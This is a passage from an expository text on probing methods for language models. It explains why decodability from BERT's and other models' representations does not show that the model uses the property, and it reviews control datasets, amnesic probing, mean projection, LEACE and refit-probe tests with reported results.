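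Researchers also use the probe to measure finer distinctions. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that probe distances, which are typically 2 to 3, differ between sentence types by roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Given the bias towards nearby words, differences this small are informative only if the relevant words are equally far apart in the sentences being compared.

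The narrow version of Hewitt and Manning's claim has held up. A linear map recovers roughly three quarters or more of the links in English newspaper sentences from many trained models, well above what word order or an untrained layer gave in 2019. The claim that the vectors contain entire trees has held up less well, because recovery depends heavily on the distance between words and on the words themselves. It is also unclear how much of the syntax a probe can recover without familiar words. Training and testing probes on nonsense sentences, with word fragments averaged and an untrained network for comparison, would help answer that.

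## What the baselines cannot show: whether the model uses the information

Even if a probe could recover every link of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's vectors, BERT might predict words without using any of those links. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the representation. The model uses the property if changing how the representation encodes it would change the model's output.

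### Why the baselines stop at decodability

Selectivity, codelength and conditional probing all compare representations with labels, so they don't depend on what the model does after the probed layer. All three scores would stay the same if we replaced every later layer with a program that always outputs "the".

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, one for sentiment and one for tense, and the later layers use only the sentiment number. A linear probe would predict tense perfectly from very few examples, but setting the tense number to zero would not change the model's output.

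Similarly, probes can predict whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from BERT's vector for any word in the sentence. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček intervened on these vectors in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* and showed that BERT uses the information only at the subject and the words that agree with it. The probing metrics they tested could not identify those words.

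A model may also use information that probes decode poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors could flip the model's answer. In the last layer, probes decoded the count well from the vectors at these positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

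### Models with no use for the property

One way to separate the two questions is to train a model on a task where the property can't help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two similar control datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. They trained sentence encoders on each control dataset and on ordinary samples of the same size, and probed all the encoders with sentences of both kinds. No target word appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so memorising words could not help. Chance accuracy is 50%.

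| Encoder | Tense: ordinary | Tense: control | Subject number: ordinary | Subject number: control | Object number: ordinary | Object number: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

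The largest gap between ordinary and control encoders is 2.6 points, so a probe can recover tense about equally well whether or not tense could help the encoder with its training task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the averaging LSTM started from random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Accuracy was still about the same for ordinary and control encoders when both started from random vectors.

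The comparison has two weaknesses. The automatic filter agreed with the standard probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably stayed in. It is also unclear how much tense helps with ordinary inference data, and if it hardly helps, we would expect equal scores. In either case, 80% accuracy is not evidence that an encoder relies on tense.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they knew what information the model needed. The model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings, so the "c" had nothing to do with the answer. The model solved the task perfectly, yet a classifier could detect the "c" from its vectors with 90% accuracy. Smaller models retained less of this irrelevant information.

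Another baseline is a second copy of the model trained on a control dataset, in which learning a particular property doesn't help with the task. The researcher compares probe accuracy on the two copies. This isolates the effect of that property's usefulness in training, which a comparison with an untrained network can't do. Belinkov recommends control datasets for sentence-level properties, where control tasks are hard to build. This requires a second training run, which is rarely practical for a large language model. Even a clear gap in accuracy would show only that the property became easier to extract because it was useful in training, not that the finished model uses it.

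### Deleting the property

A more direct test is to remove the property from a trained model's representations and see whether its behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT using iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it used. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

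h′ = h − (w · h)w

They then trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe scored no more than about one point above the majority-class baseline. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Deleting directions can make BERT's predictions worse regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

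| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction: property deleted | Word prediction: random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
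| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by about 4. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, deleting the tag information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, compared with 43% to 34% on nouns. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

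Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that can be decoded from BERT's last layer but that BERT apparently doesn't use there. Probes predicted them about 25 points above the majority baseline, but deleting them did not lower accuracy. With the word hidden, deleting them from some middle layers did lower accuracy, so BERT may use them earlier.

Elazar and colleagues also reported no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion (rank correlation about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because they tested only six properties and raw accuracy doesn't account for the majority baseline. Subtracting that baseline from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction to 0.77. The losses also follow exactly the same order as the number of deleted directions, so we can't tell from these results how closely decodability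 and use are related in general. The phrase-boundary result does show that high decodability doesn't guarantee use.

### When deletion removes too much

Deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30. To test whether such deletions removed more than the label information, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, word prediction recovered fully. With dependency labels, it recovered only to 73.8%, so that deletion must have removed other useful information too.

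Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) did not replicate the result for the 45 tags in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They needed 765 projections for those tags. Deleting the targeted directions reduced word prediction accuracy to 14.6%, and deleting random directions reduced it further, to 4.9%.

They got much clearer results with mean projection, which deletes one direction per label. That direction is the difference between the label's average vector and the average of the rest. Deleting 45 such directions lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. A third method, LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy to 71.0%. These results are better evidence that BERT uses part of speech than the original ones, but the size of the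 effect still depends on the method. For dependency labels, probes scored 14.3% after either method, yet word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection and only to 86.8% with LEACE.

Comparison with random directions can't rule out damage to correlated properties, which Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, examined. Suppose a model predicts a person's profession from the sign of the first of two numbers, while the second encodes gender. If profession and gender are correlated in the probe's training data, a gender probe may use a tilted direction such as (0.6, 0.8). For a person with the vector (0.5, 1), deleting this direction gives

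(0.5, 1) − 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12)

The first number has changed sign, so the model now predicts a different profession, although it never used gender. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can rely on other features even when gender features alone would let it classify perfectly. Retraining a layer with the gender labels added back should expose the damage, but less reliably when gender and profession are strongly correlated, because gender then helps the layer guess the profession.

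### When deletion leaves the property in place

Many researchers delete only the single direction that a probe found. If performance holds up, they conclude that the model doesn't use the property. *Refit the Probe* shows why this conclusion can be wrong.

Suppose a layer stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the altered vectors can read the second copy, and so can the rest of the model. If the model reads only the first copy, its performance drops even though the layer still encodes y.

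The paper's main experiments used small four-layer models of five types, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network. They learned three tasks:

- parity, or whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones
- the combined result of a series of permutations of three objects
- how deeply the brackets in a string are nested

The probes predicted the same labels that the models had learned to output, so we know that the models need this information. This makes the experiments a good test of deletion methods.

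The probes had also outperformed the control probes with swapped label series, scoring 100% versus about 24% on nesting depth and at least 94% versus about 18% on permutations.

The paper's author, Yuhang Jiang, then deleted one probe direction and trained a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. On parity and permutations, the models themselves lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that they didn't need the information. (An appendix gives larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, without explaining the discrepancy.)

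Iterative nullspace projection, with up to 100 of the 128 dimensions deleted, gave very different results. The losses below are again shares of accuracy above chance:

| Task | Model | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions | New probe's accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 95% | 0% | 66% | 50% |
| Parity | Mamba | 46% | 0% | 51% | 50% |
| Parity | LSTM | 97% | 0% | 86% | 50% |
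| Permutations | Transformer | 97% | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| Permutations | Mamba | 97% | 1% | 22% | 17% |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 93% | 59% | 31% | 9% |

For permutations, the deletion removed nearly all the target information, and the damage was specific to the probe directions. The other rows are harder to interpret. On bracket depth, deleting random directions did so much damage that Jiang also compared the methods at 32 directions. There, the transformer lost 83% when probe directions were deleted and 4% when random ones were. On parity, a new probe still reached 86% accuracy on the LSTM after the deletion, so by the paper's own standard, the LSTM's large loss doesn't show that it needed the deleted information.

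One of the four Mamba models trained on parity gave the opposite result. After 23 deletions at its last layer, a new probe scored 51%, but the model still solved the task. Only a normalisation step and the output head follow that layer, so the answer must have remained in the activations in a form that a linear probe could not detect. Even a complete linear deletion that leaves behaviour unchanged therefore does not prove that the model doesn't use the information.

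A probe's direction can also be a poor guide to which parts of a representation affect behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true-or-false probe's direction into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many components, few of them active at once. Deleting the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour about a third as often as deleting features chosen partly by how active they were.

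### The order of tests

Researchers should run baselines before claiming that a model encodes a property, and then intervene on the model before claiming that it uses the property. The baselines come first because deletion relies on a probe to find the directions to remove. Elazar and colleagues also deleted the directions found by probes trained on a control task. Deleting these hurt word prediction more than deleting random directions did, because the control probes had learned to identify words, which BERT needs to do. A probe that had only memorised word labels could therefore pass a deletion test.

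After deleting a property, the researcher should train a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting any change in behaviour:

| New probe | Model's behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Unchanged | Nothing about use, since the property is still available |
| Succeeds | Worse | The model needs something in the deleted directions, but not necessarily the property |
| Fails | Unchanged | The model doesn't need the property in linear form at this layer |
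| Fails | Worse than with random deletion | The model probably uses the property, unless the deletion also removed correlated information |

Changing a property's value is often a better test than deleting the property. For example, a researcher can alter BERT's vectors to encode a plural subject instead of a singular one, then check whether BERT switches from "locks" to "lock". Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared both approaches on this task. They scored each method on how fully it changed the target property, the subject's number, and how little it changed the number of a nearby noun. Methods that changed the value outperformed deletion at every layer, though no method was reliable across all layers. The scores came from separately trained probes, so they could miss changes those probes could not detect.
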